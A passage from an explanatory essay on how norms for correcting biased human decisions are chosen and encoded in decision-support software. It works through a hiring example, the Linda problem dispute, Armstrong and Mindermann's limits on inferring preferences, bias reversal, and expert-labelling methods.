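# Sources of norms for correcting decision bias, and the reliability of encoding them in decision-support systems

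## What counts as a biased decision, and by what standard?

A decision-support system is software that recommends, scores or checks a decision for which a person remains responsible. Examples include a program that ranks job applications for a recruiter and a risk score that a judge reads before setting bail. Developers often build such systems by training a model on past decisions. A model trained only to predict or reproduce what people decided is called an imitative learner. An accurate imitative learner is useful if the people decided well, but it also repeats their mistakes, because the training data don't show which decisions were mistakes.

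The word "bias" has a clear meaning only relative to a norm, a standard for how a decision ought to be made rather than how people usually make it. Anyone who wants software to correct human decisions therefore needs a norm. Experts, legislators, economists and statisticians all propose norms, and someone has to choose one and turn it into code, training labels or written instructions.

### A hiring example

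Suppose two groups of 100 people, A and B, apply for the same kind of job. Recruiters read the applications and draw up a shortlist. An outside audit later judges which of the 200 applicants were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified, according to the audit | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified people on the shortlist | 54 | 28 |
| Unqualified people on the shortlist | 4 | 6 |
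| Total on the shortlist | 58 | 34 |

The recruiters picked 90 per cent of the qualified applicants in group A and 70 per cent of those in group B. A model that copied them perfectly would shortlist the same 58 people from group A and 34 from group B, and it would score 100 per cent on agreement with the record, the usual measure of an imitative learner. The hiring record contains the applications and the recruiters' choices, but not the audit's finding. In group B, it labels all 66 people the recruiters turned down as rejected, although 12 were qualified and 54 were not.

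Decision bias is a systematic departure of decisions from a stated norm. Noise is unsystematic scatter among decisions that should be the same under that norm. Suppose the norm is that qualified applicants should have the same chance of being shortlisted whatever their group. Noise, such as a tired reader or a badly laid-out CV, might explain why the recruiters missed six qualified people in group A. The same amount of noise alone would have led them to miss about four of the 40 qualified applicants in group B, but they missed 12. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap this wide would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred such rounds of hiring (by the ordinary test for comparing two proportions). Bias is therefore the better explanation, though a single round cannot prove it.

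Noise and bias call for different remedies. Averaging the views of several recruiters reduces noise, since their independent errors tend to cancel, but it does not remove a bias they all share. Whether the recruiters count as biased also depends on the norm. Someone who looks only at how they treated unqualified applicants finds no bias, because 10 per cent of those applicants got through in each group. Mathematicians and computer scientists have written down many such norms, called fairness criteria, and these do not all agree.

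### Three kinds of account

Descriptive accounts of decision-making describe how people decide, normative accounts describe how an ideal decision-maker would decide, and prescriptive accounts describe how a real person should decide, given limited time, memory and attention. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued for the prescriptive approach on the grounds that it seems perverse to fault people for not using a strategy that would need a brain the size of a blimp.

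In the hiring case, the table of shortlisting rates is descriptive. The rule "Weigh every fact that bears on the job, and nothing else, for all 200 applicants" is normative. A sensible prescription for a recruiter with one afternoon might be a short checklist, applied to each file in the same order. Software can do sums that a person cannot, so a prescription for a recruiter who uses it can be closer to the normative ideal, but it still requires such an ideal.

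### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists evaluate judgement by two main kinds of standard, coherence and correspondence. Coherence criteria rest on logic or some other formal model, while correspondence criteria rest on accuracy in predicting or judging real events (Dunwoody, 2009, *Introduction to the special issue*). Kenneth Hammond introduced these terms as a tool for research on judgement and decision-making (Polonioli, 2015, *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*).

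A coherence test asks whether a person's judgements fit together. Somebody who prefers candidate X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X fails it, and would in principle pay a little for each swap and go round in circles getting poorer. Somebody who gives a 70 per cent chance to rain tomorrow and a 50 per cent chance to no rain fails it too. Expected utility theory extends the idea to choice under uncertainty. It starts from a utility function *u*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is, and scores an action *a* by weighting each outcome *o* by its probability:

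EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

A coherent decision-maker takes the action with the highest score, but coherence restricts *u* itself very little. A recruiter who always values a hire from group A above an equally able hire from group B can pass every test of coherence.

Correspondence tests compare judgements with the facts. One such test is whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster said 70 per cent. Another is whether the people on a shortlist turn out to do the job well. A judgement can be coherent and still fail these tests. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist, gives the example of a person who puts the chance of heads at 0.9 and of tails at 0.1. The numbers add up to 1, as they should, but are wrong for any ordinary coin. Experts can show the opposite mixture. Adam and Reyna found that some of experts' judgements about sexually transmitted infections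 matched the facts closely, while others contained large errors of coherence.

Correspondence, which judges predictions against outcomes, is difficult to apply to hiring, even though it seems the obvious standard. The firm can observe how its recruits perform but never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. It must also decide which outcome to use, such as first-year sales, a manager's rating, or whether the recruit is still there after five years. Sales records can show whether a prediction of first-year sales was accurate, but not whether first-year sales were the right outcome to predict.

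### The Linda problem

A long dispute between the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on one side and Gerd Gigerenzer on the other showed how much the choice of standard matters. Its best-known case concerns a fictional woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student with a deep concern about discrimination. They asked people to rank several statements about her by probability. About 85 per cent ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

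This counts as a mistake under the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people answer by resemblance. On their account, Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and the rule does not apply to resemblance.

Gigerenzer accepted that people give this answer but denied that it is an error. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, he argued that most of the supposed errors in probabilistic reasoning do not violate probability theory. One reason he gave was the frequentist view of probability, on which the laws of probability describe repeated events, such as the share of tellers in a large population, and do not clearly apply to whether one particular woman is a teller. His other reason was that the norm is "content-blind".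 He pointed out in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) that a reader can apply the conjunction rule without looking at the description of Linda. Ordinary readers use the description to work out what the question means. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday English, and "Linda is a bank teller", placed next to the longer option, can suggest a teller who is *not* a feminist. He cited studies in which some 20 to 50 per cent of participants seemed to read it that way. He considered this an intelligent use of language, and thought that an experimenter who marks it wrong has applied the wrong norm.

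He could also cite the finding that violations of the conjunction rule fall from about 85 per cent to 20 per cent or less when experimenters ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that Gigerenzer's position, which they called "normative agnosticism", was far too permissive. They argued that someone who gives a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its opposite has surely made a mistake, even about a single event. They added that the conjunction rule doesn't require numbers, only that if A and B are both true, then A is true. They also had evidence that didn't depend on the word "probable". Most people chose to bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller rather than on her being a bank teller, although the bank teller bet pays off whenever the other does.

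Kahneman and Tversky had themselves reported in 1983 that frequency wording affects answers to problems like Linda's, and Gigerenzer agreed that they were first. They thought the wording had this effect because counting makes the overlap between the two sets easy to see. To test this, they asked separate groups of Stanford students about 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. Of the students who estimated the numbers of bank tellers and feminist bank tellers side by side, 64 per cent obeyed the rule that the second number cannot exceed the first. Among students who saw only one category, the typical estimate was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer answered that none of these students had contradicted himself, because none had seen both questions. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to saying that a drug trial proves nothing because no patient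 took both drugs.

Kahneman and Tversky seem to be right on the narrow question of Linda. The linguistic objection is a serious one, but it does not explain all of the data. When they changed the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, violations dropped from 85 to 57 per cent, which suggests that misreading explains a good part of the effect but leaves a good part unexplained. The bets are even harder to explain as a misreading. These results do not refute Gigerenzer's broader complaint. In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, the philosopher Peter Vranas concluded that Gigerenzer's main point was much milder than agnosticism, namely that norms for single cases may well exist but researchers had assumed them dogmatically. Gigerenzer (2001) similarly argued that constructing a norm requires first analysing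 the situation, including the class of cases that people have in mind when they judge.

To an outsider, oddly little of the quarrel concerns what people do. Both sides knew that the wording of the question changes the answers. They also disagreed about overconfidence, and Kahneman and Tversky themselves described that disagreement as "normative, not descriptive". More than twenty years later, Gigerenzer (2018) was making the same complaint about behavioural economists. He wrote that they had read departures from rational choice theory as flaws in the mind and not in the theory.

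### Can evidence pick the norm?

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tried to settle the dispute with data. Both camps had argued about the answer that most people give, so Stanovich and West studied which people give which answer. They borrowed a principle from Paul Slovic and Tversky, who had suggested in 1974 that people who understand a sound rule better should be more willing to accept it. If more able and reflective people tend to give the textbook answer, that counts in favour of the textbook norm. If they tend to reject it, the norm may be wrong, either in general or for that problem.

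They first checked whether the mistakes were just noise, such as passing lapses of attention. Noise on one task should not predict noise on another, yet scores on several quite different reasoning tasks correlated at 0.25 to 0.40. Then they gave the Linda problem to 150 people. The 121 who broke the conjunction rule had averaged 82 points lower on the SAT, the American college admissions test, than the 29 who followed it. By their principle, this result supports Kahneman and Tversky's view that breaking the rule is an error.

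Another problem gave the opposite result. It asked for the chance that a randomly chosen person who tests positive for a disease has it, when the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test catches every case but also gives a false positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is just under 2 per cent. (Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure.) The people who answered "over 90 per cent" had higher cognitive ability than those who gave a low answer near the correct one. Stanovich and West took this as a sign that the usual norm might not suit such problems, and other researchers have disputed its use there. But the person in this problem was chosen at random, so the 2 per cent follows from the numbers. It seems more likely that able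 people sometimes make the same mistake, which is a serious difficulty for a method that treats their agreement as a guide.

The correlations this method relies on are also weak. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, intelligence correlates at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 with performance on tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, so it accounts for about 4 to 12 per cent of the variation. Stanovich et al. (2013) report that myside bias, the tendency to favour arguments for one's own side, shows very little relation to intelligence, so the method provides almost no evidence about whether even-handedness is the right norm. It is also unclear what a positive correlation proves, since people with high test scores may simply have had more schooling in the textbook rules.

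The approach still has some value, because evidence that a norm loses support as people understand it better is a good reason to reconsider the norm. But concluding that a rule is right because able people accept it requires assuming that understanding leads people towards the right rules, and test scores alone don't establish that.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume described the general form of this gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morals shift without warning from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be, and said they owe the reader an explanation of how the second kind follows from the first. Philosophers still argue over how far his point reaches, but a modest version of it is hard to deny: premises that only describe do not yield a substantive conclusion about what anyone should do unless a further premise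 connects the two. The fact that recruiters shortlisted 58 people from A and 34 from B implies nothing about whom they should have shortlisted. Ten thousand more records of the same kind would only make the description more precise.

The audit in the hiring example relies on more than observation, because "qualified" is partly a normative word. An auditor can observe that an applicant has four years' experience, no degree and a score of 71 on a skills test. To call her qualified, the auditor must also judge that four years are enough, that experience can replace a degree, and that 71 is a pass. An auditor with stricter views about degrees would report different totals from the same 200 files, and therefore a different measure of the recruiters' bias. Even if everyone accepts the audit's list of qualified applicants, it is a further normative judgment that qualified people ought to have an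 equal chance of being shortlisted, whichever group they belong to.

If the firm added the audit's list to the training data and told the developers to treat it as the right answer, it would give the model a normative signal, which is information about which decisions are right or wrong, not just what people decided. The copy that shortlists 58 and 34 has had no such signal.

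## Why can a system that imitates people not correct their biases by itself?

An imitative learner is scored on its agreement with past decisions, so every correction lowers its score. Suppose a developer changes the perfect copy of the recruiters so that it also shortlists the 12 qualified people in group B whom they turned down. Agreement drops to 188 out of 200, or 94 per cent. A version that matched the audit exactly would also add the six people missed in group A and drop the ten unqualified people from the shortlist, and would score 86 per cent. Removing 12 randomly chosen qualified people from the shortlist would lower the score by the same amount as adding the 12 from group B, because the score depends only on the number of disagreements.

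Many systems use a finer measure, the cross-entropy loss. The model gives each option a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person took. Suppose the recruiters rejected a qualified applicant. If the model gave her a 10 per cent chance of making the shortlist, the loss is about 0.11, and if it gave her a 90 per cent chance, the loss is about 2.3. Training minimises the total loss, so it moves the model towards the recruiters' answer whether or not they were right.

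### Centaur

Centaur is a recent imitative learner on a very large scale. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They applied the cross-entropy loss only to the people's responses. On participants held out of training, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, and the older models about 57 per cent.

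One of their tests shows how much this goal differs from correcting people. In an earlier study, people had tried to predict the moves of either another person or an artificial agent in simple economic games, and they had struggled with the artificial agent. Centaur did too, predicting humans correctly 64 per cent of the time and the artificial agent 35 per cent of the time. Binz and colleagues rightly counted the low figure as a success, because they wanted a model that fails where people fail. The same figure would be a failure in software meant to help people predict artificial agents.

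Other researchers doubt that Centaur is as human as these results suggest. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues tested the model and reported that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). Science (2025) reported similar criticisms, including that the model could recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) argue that its fundamental limitation is how it understands instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people think.

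Centaur may still be useful to psychologists. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a project that replaced human participants with Centaur, simulating 25 people in each experiment. AI agents developed theories from the simulated choices, which the researchers then checked against ten experiments on real people. According to the paper's subtitle, theories from simulated data can generalise to humans.

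The outcome of this argument matters little for correcting bias. A later version might have a human memory span and human reaction times, but that would make it a better copy of people, including their mistakes. It may also be unclear which of their choices are mistakes. In one of the sample tasks that Binz and colleagues print, a person takes a certain 3 points over an 80 per cent chance of 4 points, which is worth 3.2 points on average. This is an error if the person wants the highest average score, but reasonable if they dislike risk. Muni, Derman and colleagues point out in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* that standard imitation methods assume experts who try to maximise their average return, although people are sensitive to risk.

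### Separating what people want from how they choose

A system could improve on imitation by working out what people are trying to achieve and helping them achieve it better. Computer scientists call the first step inverse reinforcement learning. It usually relies on the assumption that people choose the best action apart from random errors, so it can infer the wrong goals when the errors are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

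Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what anyone could infer from behaviour without an assumption about how rational people are. Their argument uses three objects. A policy π is a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The three fit together like this:

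*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and wants to recover the reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. A flawless successor to Centaur would provide this knowledge, but *R* would still be difficult to recover.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So no amount of observed behaviour can rule out any reward function. They call this a case of the gap between "is" and "ought".

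The hiring record has the same problem as the theorem, even if we leave out unrealistic explanations such as a person who plans by ignoring what they want. The recruiters may want the best people from both groups but underrate group B because they don't know the colleges its members attended, which is a fault in the planner. They may judge everyone accurately but place less value on hiring someone from group B, which is a difference in the reward function. Or they may care about something that the files leave out, such as willingness to work at weekends, which fewer people in group B offer. Each explanation can account for the same 58 and 34 names, but the firm would want to respond very differently to each. In the first case it would want to give the recruiters better information, and in the last it would want to examine whether the job needs weekend work at all.

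In practice, the firm could investigate by adding weekend availability to the application form and seeing whether the gap closes. This would be good evidence if we assume that the recruiters judge the same way before and after the change. Without that assumption, a planner that treats the new form differently would fit the results just as well.

### How costly a wrong guess can be

Regret measures the cost of following a policy when *R* is the true reward function. It is the difference between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the one the system follows:

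Reg(π, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*^π(*R*)

Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about this quantity. Whatever policy the system follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that is possible at all:

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)

A small example explains the factor of one half. Suppose that, under the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the best scores 100 and the worst 0. The system follows a policy that scores 70, so its regret is 30. If the reward function is reversed, every score changes sign. The worst policy becomes the best, with a score of 0, and the system's policy scores −70, so its regret is 70. Whatever policy the system follows, the two regrets add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more, which is half the gap. The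 observed behaviour can't rule out the reversed reward function, because every reward function fits that behaviour.

This result describes the worst case and gives no reason to expect a real system to do so badly. It means only that anyone who promises better performance must be relying on an assumption about people as well as data about them.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

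When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. They then construct three explanations of a policy that are absurd but very short:

- The person wants nothing. The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless.
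- The person wants exactly what they do. Each action they take has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do. The rewards from the previous explanation change sign, and the planner always picks the lowest.

If the recruiters' choices matched exactly what they wanted, they would have no biases to correct, and a helpful system would leave their shortlist unchanged. If they wanted the opposite of what they chose, it would replace the 92 people they shortlisted with the 108 they rejected.

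These explanations are short because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because a program can always recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A believable explanation seems to need much more code. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a complete account of what people want would have to quantify this and hundreds of other biases.

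Simplicity alone also cannot distinguish what the recruiters want from its exact opposite. Anyone who has a believable explanation of their behaviour can reverse the reward function and reverse the planner to match. The new explanation fits the same behaviour and is only two minus signs longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy and that the three absurd explanations fit, and the regret bound is also a theorem. The results about simplicity are only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the believable explanation is the single character "0" and all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers, take little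 code. They rely on intuition to judge how little code is enough, and what makes a language reasonable is an old open question.

The claim that believable explanations are longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture. The evidence offered for it is the long, unsuccessful search for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, and the 1974 work by Slovic and Tversky from which Stanovich and West took their principle about understanding. People in that study disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument, which suggests that a judgement of rationality depends on who makes it and when. But the main argument doesn't need the conjecture. If a believable explanation and its reverse are about equally long, a system can't use simplicity to choose between them, and acting on the wrong one would do great harm.

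Opposite goals can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that his cards are better. Somebody who could read her reasoning step by step could tell which goal she had, provided they knew what each step stood for. Nobody knows this for a human brain.

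### Models that beat the people they copy

A statistical model of a judge can make better judgements than the judge, a well-known finding that seems to contradict all this. The psychologists Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes drew attention to it in the 1970s. This happens because a formula fitted to many past ratings captures how the judge usually weighs the evidence. It leaves out the effects of mood, tiredness and the order of the files, because these have no stable connection with anything in a file. The formula therefore applies the judge's policy more consistently than the judge does.

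Averaging people's judgments preserves a bias they share. Fitting a formula to those judgments also preserves it, because the bias is consistently related to information in the files. Suppose recruiters rate applicants' skill and shortlist everyone who gets 60 or more. Each rating equals the applicant's true skill, minus 5 points for anyone in group B, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the files show each applicant's group, a formula fitted to thousands of these ratings will drop the random errors and keep the 5-point penalty.

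Whether the formula helps people in group B depends on how close they are to the line. If two applicants, one from each group, both had a true skill of 70, the recruiters would shortlist the one from group A about 84 per cent of the time and the one from group B about 69 per cent of the time, while the formula would shortlist both. At a true skill of 62, the recruiters would shortlist them about 58 and 38 per cent of the time. The formula would always shortlist the applicant from group A and never the one from group B, who would lose the chance that the recruiters' random error had provided.

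Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, model an algorithm that learns to predict people's decisions. They prove, more generally, that as the people become more biased against a group, the algorithm's predictions for that group get worse or stay the same, even when the decisions contain random error.

### When biased decisions lead to the opposite bias

Firms often train software on how well the people they hired did the job, instead of on whom the recruiters chose. Rambachan and Roth's main result is that, under certain conditions, the more biased the hiring managers were against a group, the more the resulting algorithm favours that group. They call this bias reversal.

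For example, suppose applicants from groups A and B have identical CVs, and expected performance in each group ranges evenly from 40 to 80. A manager can tell at the interview where each applicant falls in this range, but nobody records it. The manager hires applicants from group A if they reach 60, but those from group B only if they reach 70. The recruits then average 70 in group A and 75 in group B. An algorithm given only the recruits' CVs, groups and performance will predict 70 for the next applicant from group A and 75 for the next one from group B, although the correct prediction for both is 60.

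The effect depends on what the algorithm learns to predict and whose data it learns from, as this summary of Rambachan and Roth's results shows, using hiring as an example.

| The algorithm predicts | It learns from | As managers become more biased against group B, its predictions for group B |
|---|---|---|
| How well a person does the job | Only the people hired | Rise |
| Whether the manager hires a person | All applicants | Fall |
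| Whether the manager hires a person who then does well, counting everyone rejected as a "no" | All applicants | Fall |

Three features of the setting together produce the reversal. Outcomes exist only for the people selected. The decision-makers apply a different threshold to one group, as if hiring its members carried an extra cost. They also know something relevant about each person that is missing from the data. Rambachan and Roth further assume that the outcome measure is unbiased, which fails if managers rate the performance of group B staff unfairly. The result can also change if the discrimination comes from stereotypes, or if the algorithm has no access to a person's group membership and cannot infer it.

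They tested the idea on records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They kept only the stops that led to a search, then deleted some of those searches to imitate police with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, an algorithm that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while one that predicted the search itself placed more of them there. Because the researchers built the bias into the data in the form their theory describes, the exercise confirms that the mechanism works on realistic data, but it is not evidence that real police bias takes this form.

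Bias reversal is a good reason to distrust the slogan "bias in, bias out", but it doesn't show that imitation can correct bias. The algorithm that reverses the bias learns from job performance or contraband, and someone had to choose these as the outcomes that matter. That choice has its own problems when the recorded outcome is only a stand-in or is missing for many people. The reversal also doesn't stop at the right point. In the example, the manager's unfairness to group B became an unearned 5-point advantage for that group, and a more prejudiced manager would have produced a larger one. The recruiters' record in the running example contains only their choices, not outcomes, so a model trained on it belongs in the second row of the table.

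### Learning biases and preferences together

Some researchers have tried to infer people's preferences and biases at the same time. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone with this bias takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. The standard formula divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is the strength of the bias.

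Evans and colleagues' program is given the route of a simulated person who walks around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. It uses Bayes's rule to calculate how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, values of *k* and amounts of random error are, given that route. In one case, the person ends up at a donut shop on two of three trips and at a vegetarian café on the other. A method that doesn't allow for temptation infers that the person prefers donuts. Their program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café but gives in to temptation when the donut shop is near. In a related experiment, 120 participants also explained such detours mainly by temptation.

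The approach works because the researchers supplied the possible biases in advance. The program can detect that someone is impatient, but it can't detect that someone underrates applicants from group B unless a programmer has listed that bias. The figure of 0.59 is also not much better than a coin toss, and it rises if the researchers assume that people rarely act at random. The data don't settle whether that assumption is true, so the researchers have to choose whether to make it.

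Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without such a list. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could in principle pick up any bias. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that they would need some assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. Depending on the version of their method, they also assumed either that the researchers know what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person's choices are close to the best ones.

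They tested both versions on simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some of the agents were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. The score was the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent always chooses the best action | 67 |
| Assume that the agent chooses well, with random slips | 80 |
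| Learn the bias, with the goals known for some tasks | 90 |
| Learn the bias, starting from a near-optimal planner | 85–86 |
| Learn the bias, without that starting point | −4 to 3 |

The last row illustrates the mathematical argument. When the researchers removed the assumption that the agents were nearly rational, the method learned essentially nothing about what they wanted. Shah and colleagues were themselves lukewarm about the better results, because a neural network is an imprecise planner. With an exact planner they reached 98 per cent for an agent that made no mistakes, against about 87 per cent with the learned planners. That comparison slightly understates their method, since the exact planner averaged only 72 per cent across all the agents. A more serious limitation is that no real people took part.

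Either assumption would cause problems in the hiring case. Assuming that the recruiters' choices are close to the best ones means assuming that their bias is small, but the firm is trying to find out how large it is. Knowing what the recruiters should have been aiming at in some of the cases would help a great deal, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the record of their choices, from something like the audit.

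*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) makes this division of labour explicit. In its general framework for learning how people decide, the researcher imposes the normative parts of the model and learns only the descriptive parts from data. Armstrong and Mindermann think people do something similar in everyday life. People constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, although the same mathematical limit applies to them as to a machine. On this view, they must share assumptions about what people generally want and what counts as a sensible way to get it, and they cannot have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

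## Can expert judgement supply the missing standard?

People who know the work well are an obvious source of this outside knowledge. The hiring audit already relies on their judgement of who is qualified.

### What experts know that records leave out

In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. By going through specific incidents with them, the researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme for new staff. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give this as an example of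 genuine skill. A developer working only from hospital records might never have included those cues in a decision-support system.

Experts may also understand aims of a decision that the recorded outcome does not capture. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate, and existing software helps them by predicting whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. But a child can be in danger, and a visit can help, even when removal is unnecessary. The workers also hear the call, which the software does not receive.

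Finally, experts can judge cases that no rule foresaw. Suppose the firm's written rule asks for a degree or four years in a similar job. An applicant who spent ten years running her parents' shop, and did every part of the job without having the title, meets neither requirement. A good recruiter can see that the rule gives the wrong result here and weigh her experience anyway.

### Turning judgement into labels

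To use this knowledge in software, a firm has to turn it into labels. It can ask several experts to rate each file independently and take the average or the majority verdict. Where they disagree, it can ask them to look again or appoint an arbiter. The result is an adjudicated reference label, which developers treat as the right answer when they train or test a model.

Expert panels are expensive, so a firm may only be able to afford reference labels for a small share of its files. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky (2020), in *Augmented Fairness*, designed a method for this situation. It starts with a decision-maker's past decisions and no true labels. An algorithm builds sets of short rules that would override some of those decisions, then requests true labels for a few files at a time, favouring those that its best rules classify with the least certainty. It uses these labels to score each rule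 set on its error rate and on the gap between two groups in the share of deserving people who get a favourable decision. (For the recruiters, this gap is 90 per cent minus 70 per cent, or 0.20.) It then recombines the better sets and repeats the process until the budget for labels runs out. The firm picks one of the resulting rule sets, some of which are more accurate and others more even-handed. If a new file meets none of the chosen rules, the original decision-maker decides.

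In one example, which predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, the rules cut the gap between men and women from 0.18 to 0.04, while the error rate rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky also report good results with true labels for just 1 per cent of the data. However, a statistical model stood in for the human decision-maker in these tests, and the true labels were recorded facts about income and reoffending, whereas a hiring panel can supply only its opinion. People can at least read the rules and reject them. They may need to, because one rule in the income example predicts a high income partly because the person is a wife, which few employers would want to defend.

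De-Arteaga and colleagues do without a panel. They use experts' past decisions, even though only one expert handled each case, and they rely on those decisions only where experts seem to agree. They first train a model to predict what the experts decide, then pick out the cases in which it gives one decision a probability of, say, 95 per cent or more. This near-certainty might only mean that one worker on the night shift takes all the calls of a certain kind and always treats them the same way. So they also calculate how each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted for slightly more, and they drop the cases in which a few people have most of the influence. The training label for each case is then:

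- the experts' decision, if the case is among those that remain
- the recorded outcome, if it is not

They prove that these labels are, on average, at least as close to the real target as the recorded outcomes are, provided that, when experts agree, their decisions match the target at least as often as the outcomes do. In the hotline data, they found high-risk cases that the workers took seriously but the recorded outcomes did not fully reflect. Their method significantly improved precision on those cases.

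The method depends on that condition, and past decisions alone cannot show whether it holds. The method keeps out milder prejudices. With a threshold of 95 per cent, a general tendency to reject one group more often enters the labels as expert agreement only if the experts nearly always decide some kind of case the same way. The recruiters shortlist 70 per cent of the qualified people in group B, so they are far from agreeing to reject the group's qualified applicants as a whole. But if every recruiter always rejected applicants from one college, the method would treat those rejections as right answers, and the firm would have no outcomes to contradict them because it had never hired anyone from that college. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often a model favours each group to look for signs of prejudice, but they accept that this comparison cannot prove prejudice or rule it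 out.

### How much experts disagree

Experts often agree much less than they expect to. A noise audit measures the disagreement by having several professionals judge the same cases separately. Nobody needs to know the right answers, because two very different answers to the same question cannot both be right.

In *Noise* (2016), Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe helping two financial services organisations run such audits. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals in one organisation and 50 in the other each put a dollar amount on two to four of them. Everyone worked on the same day, without knowing that the study was about reliability. For every pair of people, the researchers divided the difference between their amounts by the average of the two. Amounts of $600 and $1,000, for instance, differ by 50 per cent of their $800 average. Executives had expected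 differences of 5 to 10 per cent, but the averages were 48 per cent in one organisation and 60 per cent in the other. Among people with at least five years in the job, they were 46 and 62 per cent, so experience made little difference.

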